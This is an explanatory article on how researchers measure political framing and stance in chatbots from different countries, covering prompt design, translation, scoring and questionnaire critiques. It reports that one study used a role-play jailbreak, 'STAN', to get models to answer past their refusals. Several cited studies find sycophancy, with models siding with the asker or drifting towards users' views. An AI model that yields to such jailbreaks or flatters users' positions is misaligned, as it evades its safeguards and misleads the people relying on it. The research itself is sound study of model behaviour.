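# Comparing how language models from different countries frame politics

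## What political framing is and how chatbots can differ in it

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Companies in the United States, China, France, Russia and several other countries build these models, and people everywhere ask them political questions. Researchers compare both the positions in the answers and their political framing. Political framing is the selection and emphasis that shape how a text presents a political issue: what the problem is, who caused it, how to judge it and what to do about it.

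Two invented answers to the question "Is Taiwan a country?" show how chatbots can differ in framing. Chatbot A replies: "Taiwan has its own elected government, army and currency. Beijing nevertheless claims the island and threatens to take it by force, and under that pressure few states recognise it. Its people have the right to decide their own future." Chatbot B replies: "Taiwan's status is unfinished business from the Chinese civil war. Beijing regards the island as part of China and has not ruled out force. Few states recognise Taiwan, though it has its own elected government, army and currency. A sudden move by either side would endanger peace, and the way forward is talks across the strait."

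A's and B's answers contain almost the same facts, and a fact-checker would pass both. But someone who read only A's answer and someone who read only B's would disagree about what the dispute is.

### Entman's four functions

The communication scholar Robert Entman gave the usual definition of framing in *Framing* (1993). To frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", where salient means easier to notice, understand or remember. Placement and repetition raise salience. The selection serves up to four functions, and A and B differ on all four.

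| Function | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Define the problem | A self-governing people under threat | An unsettled dispute that could turn violent |
| Diagnose the cause | Beijing's claim and its pressure on other states | A civil war that never formally ended |
| Judge morally | The islanders have a right to choose | Whoever moves first is at fault |
| Suggest a remedy | Let the islanders decide | Talks |

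A frame does not have to perform all four functions. In early 2025, ChatGPT answered that whether Taiwan is a country depends on how one defines "country", and it separated the island's de facto independence from its disputed legal status, as *'Let's talk about something else'* (Global Voices, 2025) reported. This answer defines the problem as one of definitions but does not say who is responsible for it. A text can also contain several frames. Zhumadilov's *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence* therefore scores the national AI strategies of 86 countries by how each divides its emphasis among frames. The same approach would suit chatbot answers that give both sides and differ mainly in how much room each side gets.

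Entman's main illustration of why this matters is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their subjects chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When one programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent chose the same programme when the description was that 400 would die. Entman added that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience, so a study of framing in chatbot answers cannot by itself show whether they persuade readers. He also warned against simply counting positive and negative terms. Counting hostile words about Beijing would pick up "threatens" in A's answer but miss nearly everything else in the table.

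### Stance, error, omission and refusal

Stance is the position a text takes for or against a stated proposition, policy, person or country. Neither A nor B answers yes or no to "Taiwan is a country", so neither has an explicit stance on it, but their frames differ. Two chatbots could also both say no but frame the answer differently, one saying that a powerful neighbour blocks recognition and the other that the island belongs to China. Frames tend to point towards stances (A's remedy is hard to reconcile with a flat no), so scores for frame and stance will often be correlated. But a study that records only agreement and disagreement will miss a difference like the one between A and B.

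A factual error is easier to check than framing. If B's answer gave the island's currency as the renminbi, anyone could look it up. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about political figures. A model judge (a language model that classifies other models' answers) compared each response with the figure's Wikipedia page. The researchers excluded the 8.8 percent of 156,486 responses that didn't match, as too unreliable to analyse. They counted these separately from refusals because they reasoned that a developer is unlikely to steer a model into inventing things.

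Omissions are harder to measure, because every frame leaves something out. Entman considered omissions part of what defines a frame. To count them, a researcher first needs a list of what belongs in the answer. Noels and colleagues drew theirs from the models themselves. If a large enough share of models mentioned a point, such as an accusation of war crimes against a politician, they counted its absence from another model's answer as an omission. This method is workable, but it misses any point that every model leaves out, and a different set of models would produce a different list.

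A refusal declines the question or gives a stock reply instead. In the Global Voices test, DeepSeek responded to a question about the 1989 Tiananmen protests with "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope." Noels and colleagues distinguished between error messages, canned replies repeated word for word across different questions, and refusals the model writes anew. None of these has a frame to score. Leaving them out of the average means a model's framing score describes only the questions it answers, which may be the less sensitive ones.

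Some researchers call part of this censorship, but they define the word differently. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) limits it to refusals caused by a prompt's political sensitivity and does not cover selective framing. Noels and colleagues apply it to both refusals and omissions, but concede that people outside the company usually cannot establish intent. Calling a refusal or omission "censorship" normally adds a claim about motive to a description of the output.

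### Where a difference can enter

There are at least five stages between the raw training text and the final answer where A and B could have started to differ.

1. Pretraining text, the mass of web pages, books and news from which a model first learns to predict words. Chinese-language and English-language writing describe Taiwan differently, and the proportions vary from one developer to the next. The text can carry one country's restrictions into another country's model: Noels and colleagues cite work in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when the prompt was in Simplified Chinese characters, but not in Traditional ones.
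2. Post-training, in which the developer adjusts the model with sample answers and with ratings of its output. Raters who prefer caution on sovereignty disputes would push a model towards B's answer.
3. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's question, usually out of sight. One added line could turn A's answer into B's with no change to the model.
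4. Filters in the public app, which are separate programs that block or replace a question or an answer. DeepSeek's V3 model discusses Tiananmen and Xi Jinping when people run it on their own computers, according to China Media Project's *deepseeking truth* (2025), so at least some of the hosted chatbot's silence came from outside the model. Moderation can also depend on where the user sits. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, sent sensitive queries to 15 models from 12 locations and found substantial geographic variation.
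5. Live web search. When a chatbot retrieves pages before answering, its account of Taiwan depends partly on what the search engine ranked highest that day.

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) lists the first four among the design choices that can give a model an ideology, intentionally or not. Law can affect any of them. A 2023 Chinese law, for example, requires generated content to "uphold core socialist values" (ChinaFile, *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*). Since all five can produce the same visible difference, readers cannot identify the cause by comparing answers alone.

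### The same model through two doors

Most users reach a model through a company's app or website, while most researchers use the company's application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send prompts straight to the model. The API normally leaves out the app's system prompt, and it normally includes web search only if the researcher turns it on. The app may also add safety filters, a memory of earlier chats, and routing, which sends each question to one of several versions of the model. So A and B could be the same model, reached once through the app and once through the API.

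*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares the apps and APIs of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The researchers sent identical prompts to both within seconds of each other, with memory off, fresh browser sessions and web search disabled where possible. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. Repeated runs of the same item agreed 96.9 percent of the time through the API and 94.8 percent through the app. Adding publicly circulated copies of the system prompts to the start of the API queries brought the API's consistency close to the app's but left the accuracy gap almost unchanged, so the system prompt, at least in those copies, does not fully explain the differences. The researchers could not confirm that the app and API ran exactly the same version of each model.

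Those tests cover knowledge, reasoning, social bias and flattery, but not how models frame political issues. The evidence closest to politics is about moderation. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found systematic differences between the web app and the API in how Gemini and ChatGPT handled sensitive statements. AI Forensics' *(S)elected Moderation* found that Gemini had election safeguards on the web but not in the API.

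The gap between app and API results doesn't always run in the same direction. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four chatbots both sides of the same personal quarrel and counted how often each chatbot cleared whoever was asking. The apps were generally more flattering than the APIs, but DeepSeek cleared the asker in 43 percent of cases through its app and 82.3 percent through its API. No fixed correction will therefore turn an API result into an app result. The gap can also change over time. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim, and in November 2025 Grok 4.1 Fast scored about the same through API and web (74.8 and 71.7). In a later round the API score was still 75, but most web scores had dropped to zero. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that companies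 make many such changes without announcing them, and the model's name stays the same.

### A score and its parts

Researchers can attribute a framing difference to the models only if each model scores about the same when asked the same question again or in different words. The difference between the two models' scores must also be larger than the variation in either model's own scores.

Suppose a scale from −1, for an answer that rests entirely on order and stability, to +1, for an answer that rests entirely on the rights of the people concerned. One can then write any single answer's score as a sum:

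score = overall average + model + language + topic + wording + chance

The model term is how far chatbot A's answers, taken across everything it writes, differ from the overall average. The language term is the shift that comes from asking in Chinese rather than English, whichever model replies. The topic term is the effect of the subject, since a question about Taiwan invites more talk of rights than one about tariffs. The wording term is the effect of asking "Is Taiwan a country?" rather than "Is Taiwan part of China?". The chance term is the remaining variation between answers to the same prompt, which arises because models normally pick each next word partly at random.

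Here are invented values for the two answers, supposing that A's user asked in English and B's in Chinese.

| Term | Chatbot A, in English | Chatbot B, in Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall average | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Model | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Language | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Topic | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Wording | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| Chance | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Score | +0.45 | −0.30 |

The models account for 0.40 of the 0.75 gap. Anyone who saw only the bottom row would attribute the whole gap to the chatbots or their countries. Separating the contributions to the gap requires asking both chatbots in both languages, on several topics and in several wordings.

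The plain sum is also too simple, because it assumes that Chinese shifts every topic by the same amount, when it might shift answers on Taiwan but not on bus fares. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a term for each pair of factors (model, language and topic) and one for all three together. The remaining spread is within cells, where a cell is one model, one language and one topic. In the paper's variance decomposition, which calculates how much of the spread in scores goes with each term, most of the language effect was in the language–topic term and most of the total spread was within cells.

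The remaining spread could come from prompt wording or from chance. Amayuelas and colleagues had used ten different prompts per cell, and they reran five models at temperature zero, which removes almost all randomness from word choice. The spread hardly shrank, which suggests that it comes from wording. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports the same sensitivity from a direct test. Changing only the contested terms in a question moved Mistral Large's stance by about one point on a five-point scale in multiple-choice answers, and changing the premise moved its open-text answers by 2.2 points. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which is based on 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries, also finds that models are inconsistent across prompts that probe the same underlying stance.

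### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a score repeats. If a model's scores on one topic vary across wordings with a standard deviation of 0.4, the difference between two models, each asked once in its own wording, has a standard error of about 0.57. That is larger than the invented gap of 0.40 between the models. With 50 separately drawn wordings per model, the standard error falls to 0.08, which is small enough to detect the gap. Asking the same wording 50 times would average out the chance variation between answers but not the effect of the wording.

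Amayuelas and colleagues checked reliability by splitting the ten texts in each cell (one model writing on one topic in one language) into two halves and correlating their scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect, reliability was 0.93 for the grid of languages and topics averaged over 11 models, but 0.40 for a single cell. Ten texts per cell are therefore enough to show how language and topic generally affect the models' framing, but not how one named model frames Taiwan in Chinese.

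A score can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing, such as the length of the answer or acquiescence, a tendency to agree with any statement. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to measure, and the standard way to check it is to compare the score with human judgement. Three people rated how far passages from the *Clash of Languages* experiment leaned to one side. On single passages, their ratings correlated with the automatic score at 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between two human raters. On averages per topic, the correlation with the automatic score was 0.51 to 0.77. The automatic score is therefore somewhat trustworthy when averaged over a topic, but much less so for a single passage.

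Comparing framing across countries raises a validity problem, because categories developed for one country can miss frames used in another, even when annotators agree on how to apply them. In *Generalizability of Media Frames*, Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues (2025) had two annotators apply 15 frame categories developed for American news to 300 Brazilian articles. Agreement was good (0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but the annotators never used the category "cultural identity", and they tended to fall back on broad categories such as "economic" when nothing specific fitted.

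### Difference and bias

Measuring how chatbots differ does not require deciding which one is neutral. The model gap between A and B is 0.40 whether the fair answer is zero, +0.3 or does not exist. Buyl and colleagues do not judge which models are neutral, and they cite philosophers, including Michel Foucault and Antonio Gramsci, who considered the idea of ideological neutrality ill-posed. Amayuelas and colleagues use a calculation that also avoids this judgement. Swapping which side of a topic counts as "for" flips the sign of the topic's scores but does not change any component of the variance.

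A critic who calls B biased has to supply a reference point, such as international law, opinion polls in Taiwan or an agreed standard of balance, and defend it. Comparing models still involves choosing a scale and which models to include. If every model leans the same way on Taiwan, the comparison will show no difference between them, and only an outside standard could reveal the lean.

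## Designing the prompts

A model's answers depend on how researchers ask. Researchers can hold constant the task, the terms, the user's apparent identity and the model's settings. Holding more of these constant makes it easier to attribute differences in the answers to the models, but makes the exchange less like an ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

### Questions and writing tasks

The simplest prompt is a direct question. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models 24 direct questions, mostly about Asia, the Middle East and Eastern Europe. The questions included whether Palestinians are oppressed, whether four Arab states were right to blockade Qatar in 2017, and which side is justified in the dispute over the Aegean islands. The models took a side in all but one of the 216 cases (o3-mini was neutral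 on Kashmir). However, some prompts permitted only two answers, such as Turkey and Greece, which left the models little room to avoid taking a side.

Direct questions keep the model on topic and produce answers that are easy to score. Open questions give the model room to answer "it depends" and to frame the issue, but its answers are less stable. Zhou and Zhang (2023), in *Red AI?*, asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in English and simplified Chinese. The content of the two answers was inconsistent for 25.4 percent of the open-ended questions and 17.6 percent of the yes/no questions.

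The answer format can also change the result within one language. *Framing the Narrative* collected answers on a five-point multiple-choice scale and as free text of at most 50 words. For its seven open-weight models (which anyone can download), matched scores from the two formats correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of neutral in 70.6 percent of cases.

A request for a description or a news article is better suited to studying framing, because the model has to select what to include. People also use chatbots this way. But a long text is harder to score, and the more the prompt specifies, the less the model selects. Amayuelas and colleagues requested, among other things, news articles about climate change "focusing on mitigation". This wording makes the articles comparable but also sets part of their emphasis in advance.

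### Neutral and loaded terms

*Framing the Narrative* contains the most direct test of how much a few words matter. The researchers wrote matched prompts that phrase the same question in the terms of opposing political camps. One pair is about whether the UK should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion", or to "the Kiev regime" in response to "Russia's special military operation". The prompts cover ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and the researchers tested them on ten models.

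The shift in the table is the average score under one camp's terms minus the average under the other's, on a five-point scale. A positive shift means the model's answers moved towards the camp whose terms the prompt used. A pair counts as reversed if its two answers fall on opposite sides of neutral.

| | Multiple choice | Open text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven open-weight models, shift | +0.51 to +1.55 | +0.27 to +0.92 |
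| Seven open-weight models, pairs reversed | 24.0% | 9.8% |
| Three closed models, shift | +0.16 to +1.01 | +0.25 to +0.36 |
| Three closed models, pairs reversed | 7.3% | 1.2% |

Every model moved in the expected direction in both formats. Among the open-weight models, the largest and smallest shifts both came from Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 27B), so a model's country of origin is a poor predictor of this kind of sensitivity. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed on 20.9 percent of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reversed on at most 0.9 percent.

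The 9.8 percent figure for open text depends on which models score the answers. Three model judges rated each answer, and the researchers used the median. With a single judge, the reversal rate would have been 7.8 percent (Command A), 8.4 percent (Gemma 3) or 20.5 percent (Llama 4 Scout). The average shifts hardly depended on the judge, with single-judge estimates differing from the median-based ones by an average of 0.09 points. The reversal rate is more sensitive because it depends on where each judge sets the boundaries of neutral.

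The paired terms differ in meaning. "Unprovoked" makes a claim about how the war began, so a model that answers the two versions differently may be responding to that claim. *Framing the Narrative* acknowledges this and describes its result as sensitivity to politically loaded wording. Either way, if a cross-country comparison uses "invasion" in the English prompt and the phrase customary in Russian state media in the Russian prompt, the effect of the term will look like an effect of the language.

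Neutral wording avoids this, but people with strong views often don't ask neutral questions. They also build in premises, such as asking how immigration depresses wages. Loaded premises moved the open-weight models' answers by 1.22 points on average, compared with 0.88 for loaded terms. A neutral prompt may not give a result halfway between the loaded ones. Compared with questions from national election surveys, loaded prompts moved answers by 0.74 points in one direction and only 0.23 in the other. It's safer to ask the neutral version and both loaded versions, and report all three.

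### Personas

A prompt can use a persona to specify whom the model should imitate ("answer as a conservative voter") or who is asking. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, used neither kind. They argued that personas bring in assumptions about identity and culture that can obscure the model's own behaviour, and that most people use chatbots without one. They put American survey questions to 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East, and asked each model which of the listed answers it preferred. They kept the models' default settings, shuffled the answer options and gave every prompt the same US location. They found no statistically significant association between a model's region and its partisan leaning, though they tested only American questions and models released in 2023 and 2024.

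The main prompt had no persona, but the fallback did. The average response rate was 66 percent, and when a model gave no valid answer, Peng and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around refusals, which told the model to play a character called STAN ("Strive To Avoid Norms"). For most models, the two prompts gave similar response patterns, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. This is some evidence that the persona did not change the answers much, but cosine similarity tends to be high whenever the scores are mostly positive numbers, as ratings from 1 to 5 are.

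Leaving out the persona makes models comparable but doesn't show how their answers change when users reveal their politics. *Framing the Narrative* tested this with 2,700 short biographies that varied ideology, race, gender, age and education. Calling the user liberal rather than conservative moved the open-weight models' answers by 0.83 points (Command A) to 1.48 points (Qwen). The other attributes had much smaller effects. Two models that answer similarly without a persona could therefore still give quite different answers to the same conservative user.

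Even a prompt without a persona may suggest who is asking. A bare survey question, for example, may well suggest a pollster or an academic. *Framing the Narrative* cites a 2026 study by Törnberg and Schimmel in which scores on the same survey questions changed with the asker's stated identity.

### Arguments and conversations

Most studies send one prompt and score one answer, so that the model's earlier replies don't influence later ones. Real users argue back, which Alali and colleagues approximated within a single prompt by adding a brief argument against the model's initial stance, or one argument for each side. They also reversed the question to check for acquiescence, and translated it into the languages of the countries involved. They used three paraphrases for each technique and took the majority answer as the model's stance.

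Two models could not answer the translated prompts. For the other seven, the changes from the direct-question stance were as follows.

| Technique | Stances changed | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opposing argument | 27 of 168 | 16% |
| Arguments for both sides | 25 of 168 | 15% |
| Reversed question | 15 of 168 | 9% |
| Local language | 30 of 126 | 24% |

Language had the largest effect, but the comparison was somewhat biased towards it. For disputes between countries with different languages, the researchers counted a change if either language produced one. They also didn't repeat the direct questions as a control, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

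No technique changed any model's stance on the oppression of Palestinians or the blockade of Qatar. These stances are based on a majority vote, though, and on Qatar one paraphrase of the direct question got the opposite answer from both Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini. Mistral-7B was the least stable model, changing its stance on 19 of the 24 issues, and Grok-3-mini was the most stable, changing on five. When asked directly about Xinjiang, Tibet and the South China Sea, DeepSeek sided with the Chinese government, unlike most of the other models.

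Longer conversations reveal drift that single prompts miss. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) re-scored 300 five-turn conversations one turn at a time. The models typically started balanced and moved towards the user's side. This drift occurred in 51.0 percent of conversations with direct probing and 36.3 percent with indirect probing, where the models conceded the user's arguments from the first turn and so had less room to shift further. Conversations are more realistic than single prompts but harder to compare, because after the first reply each model is responding to a different exchange.

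### Rewordings, repeats and temperature

Studies differ widely in how they divide their queries between rewordings of a question, which average out the effect of phrasing, and repeats of the same wording, which average out only chance variation in the answers. They also use different temperatures (a higher temperature makes a model's word choice more random).

| Study | Wordings | Repeats of each | Temperature |
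| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and Zhang | 1 per question | 1 | 0 |
| Alali and colleagues | 3 per question and technique | 1 | 0.9 |
| Amayuelas and colleagues | 10 per cell and side | 1 | 0.7 |
| Peng and colleagues | 1 per question, options shuffled | 10 | 1.0 where adjustable |
| *Framing the Narrative* | 5 items per topic, country and side | 5 | Model's default |

Repeats make it possible to score consistency as well as direction. Peng and colleagues classified each answer as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral and calculated:

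score = (Democratic − Republican) / total × (1 − entropy / log₂ 3)

Entropy measures how spread out the answers are. It is 0 if all the answers are the same and log₂ 3, about 1.58, if they are split evenly among the three categories. Eight Democratic answers and two neutral ones have an entropy of 0.72, which lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.44. A score of zero is ambiguous because ten neutral answers and an even split between the parties both produce it.

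The number of repeats a study needs depends on the model. *Framing the Narrative* sent each loaded-term prompt five times in multiple-choice form. Command A's answers never crossed neutral, but Qwen's did for 10.9 percent of prompts. Repeats make the scores for the chosen questions more precise, but they give no information about other questions. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had three models rate 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages, ten times each, giving 67,200 responses. The answers leaned towards Ukraine in every language, most strongly in Ukrainian. To check whether the ranking of countries depended on particular statements, Chupilkin also removed each matched pair of statements in turn, and the ranking hardly changed.

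Setting the temperature to zero makes results easier to reproduce, which is why Zhou and Zhang did it. But it hides the range of answers users would see at ordinary settings, and it doesn't guarantee identical output. Amayuelas and colleagues found that one provider was serving the same model from two different back ends.

### Fresh sessions and web search

Earlier messages can influence an answer even when they concern another subject. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters through its memory and custom instructions, then asked eight questions on unrelated topics. ChatGPT adapted its answers to the politics it inferred. Starting a fresh session for every prompt, with memory off, prevents one question from affecting the next. The answers are then closer to what a new user would see than to what someone who has used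 the chatbot for a year would see.

Web search raises a similar trade-off. With search off, differences between answers come from the model and its instructions, and repeating the test a month later will not pick up newer news. But many people ask chatbots about current events, where search matters most. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes a chatbot, built on GPT 5.1, that could search only left-leaning or only right-leaning American news sites. Its answers slanted the same way as its sources, but the system prompt also told the model which perspective to convey, so the sources were not the only cause.

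Researchers who leave search on should save the retrieved pages and measure their slant separately. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), for example, compares the political balance of results from four search engines with media consumption, opinion polls and the 2020 US election result.

### Translation

To measure the effect of prompt language, researchers need to ask the same question in each language. They usually check a translated prompt by back-translation, in which a second translator who has not seen the original translates the prompt back, and the researchers compare the result with the original.

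Alali and colleagues asked models in English which side "is justified" in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Their Ukrainian prompt keeps the word "justified", but their machine-translated Russian prompt has roughly "came forward" instead. None of the seven models changed sides on this issue, so the mistranslation did no visible harm. If one had, the change would have looked like an effect of language.

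Amayuelas and colleagues made checking easier by assembling every prompt from short fixed phrases: a sentence frame, a topic, an aspect of it, a policy phrase and a stance word such as "supporting" or "opposing". One model translated the phrases, and two back-translators and a model judge from other model families checked each of the 1,770 phrases. This makes it easy to trace an error to a particular phrase, but fixed phrases can fit awkwardly into languages such as Russian and Greek, where a noun's ending depends on its role in the sentence.

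One back-translator returned the exact original wording for 46.2 percent of the phrases, and the other did so for 63.2 percent. These figures understate the quality of the translations, because a correct translation often comes back as a synonym. The Spanish for "supporting", for example, came back as "in favor of". The model judge gave 88.9 percent of the phrases its top score for equivalence. Both kinds of check flagged 124 phrases, of which 94 were stance words and none were topics or sentence frames. The judge marked 29 of the 225 stance words as possibly having changed sides in translation. Human reviewers had not finished examining the flagged phrases, so the number of real errors is unknown.

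That study did not include a second, independent translation of every prompt, which is the proper way to test whether translation choices explain the language effect. Changing the language moved the score by 0.284, while swapping one stance word for a synonym moved it by 0.163 on average and changing the model moved it by 0.085. To explain the language effect, a different translation would have to move the score much more than a synonym does. But even a synonym moved it about twice as much as the choice of model.

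A baseline of non-political questions also helps show how much of the inconsistency between answers is due to politics. In Zhou and Zhang's experiment, the English and Chinese answers were consistent for 85.3 percent of science questions, 77.9 percent of political questions and 72.6 percent of political questions about China. Since the answers to 14.7 percent of science questions were inconsistent, about half of the 27.4 percent inconsistency on political questions about China would probably have been there whatever the topic.

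Some terms have no neutral translation. The sea between Iran and Arabia is usually called the Persian Gulf in Persian and the Arabian Gulf in Arabic, so a translator who follows normal usage changes the question's political slant. For Taiwan, the Chinese word 统一 can be translated as either "unification" or "reunification", and the second implies that the island was previously part of the same country. Researchers can describe what a term refers to without using the term, or use each side's term in both languages and compare the results.

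### A worked prompt set

The invented prompts below cover Taiwan in English and simplified Chinese. The first three rows contain the same question worded neutrally, in favour of Taipei and in favour of Beijing.

| Prompt | English | Simplified Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral question | If Beijing tries to take control of Taiwan, should other countries supply weapons to Taipei? | 如果北京试图控制台湾，其他国家是否应该向台北提供武器？ |
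| Taipei's terms | If Beijing tries to annex Taiwan, should other countries supply weapons to Taiwan's government? | 如果北京试图吞并台湾，其他国家是否应该向台湾政府提供武器？ |
| Beijing's terms | If Beijing tries to reunify Taiwan with the mainland, should other countries supply weapons to the Taiwan authorities? | 如果北京试图实现台湾与大陆的统一，其他国家是否应该向台湾当局提供武器？ |
| Description | Explain the Taiwan issue to someone who has never heard of it. | 请向从未听说过台湾问题的人解释这个问题。 |
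| Writing task | Write a short news article about relations between Beijing and Taipei. | 请写一篇关于北京与台北关系的短新闻。 |

Naming the capitals, Beijing and Taipei, avoids choosing between "China and Taiwan" and "the mainland and Taiwan". The phrase "the Taiwan issue" (台湾问题) is less neutral than it looks, because it is Beijing's usual term. At least one version of the prompt should therefore use "the Taiwan Strait dispute" instead.

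Each of the five rows has five rewordings, which makes 25 English prompts. Two independent translations add 50 Chinese prompts, and two back-translators check each one. The researchers send every prompt three times through the API to two American and two Chinese models. Each prompt is a single turn in a fresh session, with no persona, default temperature and web search off. If results again vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.4, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.25 for one row in one language, and 0.11 for all five rows together. Using the same wordings for every model should reduce both standard errors somewhat.

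Sending the 75 prompts three times to each of four models requires 900 calls. Having three model judges score every answer takes another 2,700, for a total of 3,600. Repeating the experiment with web search on would bring the total to 7,200.

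## Fixed-choice questions and paired statements

Free text is hard to score, so many researchers instead give models a questionnaire written for people. The model picks from a short list of answers, each answer has a number, and the numbers add up to a score. This method takes little work and allows direct comparison with human respondents, but the score may depend on both the question format and the model.

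### Political tests and opinion surveys

The best-known questionnaire of this kind is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree, with no neutral option. Weighted sums of the answers place each respondent on two scales, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. To test a model, a researcher typically sends it each statement with the four options and an instruction to pick one.

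Opinion surveys work in much the same way. The World Values Survey, for example, asks people in many countries about subjects such as migration, trust and happiness, so researchers can compare a model's answers with those of Americans or Taiwanese.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent and manageable basis for large comparisons. It concedes that two scales cannot capture everything in an open answer, but cites work by David Rozado in which models leaned in the same direction on a range of tests.

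### The case against forced answers

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) is the standard critique of giving the Political Compass Test to language models. Of the 12 studies it reviewed, ten used prompts designed to force a choice. The researchers then tested ten models without forcing. Four never gave a valid answer, and the highest rate of valid answers was 75.8 percent, from a version of Mistral 7B. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63 percent gave arguments for both sides and 6 percent were refusals. Forced scores for these models therefore described behaviour that users would seldom have seen.

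How the prompt forced a choice also affected whether some models complied. The Llama 2 models did so when given a plain instruction to choose, but not when the prompt added "or I will lose my job". The two GPT-4 models gave few or no valid answers whatever the prompt.

Röttger and colleagues next varied the wording for the two most compliant models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. When they asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement, its score moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) on the two scales. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart. Still, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings, which somewhat supports the claim that the test at least shows correctly which way the models lean.

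Finally, the researchers asked the same two models to take a clear side on each statement in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in multiple-choice form but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model shifted from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement. A tendency to agree in multiple-choice answers would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency to disagree in free text.

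Those models are now old, but the objection still applies. In *Framing the Narrative*, 2026 models' multiple-choice and free-text answers often disagreed. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, simulated 32 million answers to four political surveys and found that results depended significantly on which of eight methods they used to get closed answers from the models. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) repeats the complaint that forced choices restrict what a model can express and don't resemble real conversations.

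There is no simple way to correct for the effects of making models choose among fixed options, because researchers disagree about what those effects are. *GYROval* (2026) summarises three conflicting findings. One group adjusted for the order and labels of the options and found that models' survey choices were then close to random. Another found that cultural differences grow when the fixed options are removed, and a third found that answers with and without fixed options were fairly consistent.

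One way to handle unstable answers is to discard them. For each politician's post, *Whose Side Are You On?* uses five multiple-choice prompts, which ask about agreement, support, alignment, favourability and compatibility, and two prompts that ask for a written reply or comment. A multiple-choice stance counts only if at least four of the five answers match and none is on the opposite side. The researchers then compare this stance with those in the two written responses, and drop the post if the three include both support and opposition or if no two match. The remaining results are more trustworthy, but they cover only the posts on which a model is consistent.

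### Asking each statement both ways

Survey designers have an older remedy for acquiescence: including statements that make opposite claims. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to disputes between the United States and China. One of its statements is that a formal American promise to defend Taiwan would do more to "preserve" than to "undermine" stability in the Taiwan Strait. The reverse statement only swaps the two verbs, so agreeing with both is contradictory.

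The answers run from +2 for "strongly agree" to −2 for "strongly disagree". To put them on a single scale from −2 (pro-China) to +2 (pro-US), the researchers change the sign of an answer whenever agreeing with that statement would favour China. If A is the signed score for the original statement and R is the signed score for its reverse, then:

net bias = (A + R) / 2

swing = |A − R| / 2

Net bias is the position that stays the same when the statement is reversed. Swing is the part of the score that depends on which version the researcher asked. Here are two invented models answering the Taiwan pair.

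| | Answer to original | Answer to reverse | Signed scores | Net bias | Swing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees with both | Agree (+1) | Agree (+1) | +1, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Holds a view | Strongly agree (+2) | Disagree (−1) | +2, +1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A study would classify both models as pro-US if it used only the original statement, but would classify the first model as pro-China if it used only the reverse.

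The method also cancels a tendency to disagree with everything, since signed scores of −1 and +1 again average to zero. This matters because models don't reliably lean towards yes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, took questions about legal texts with two named options, such as "valid" and "void", and rephrased them as yes/no questions. In English, five models chose the equivalent of the second option, now "no", 31 to 203 percent more often. When asked whether they disagreed, which reversed the meaning of "no", four of the five still answered "no" more often than they had chosen the second named option. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

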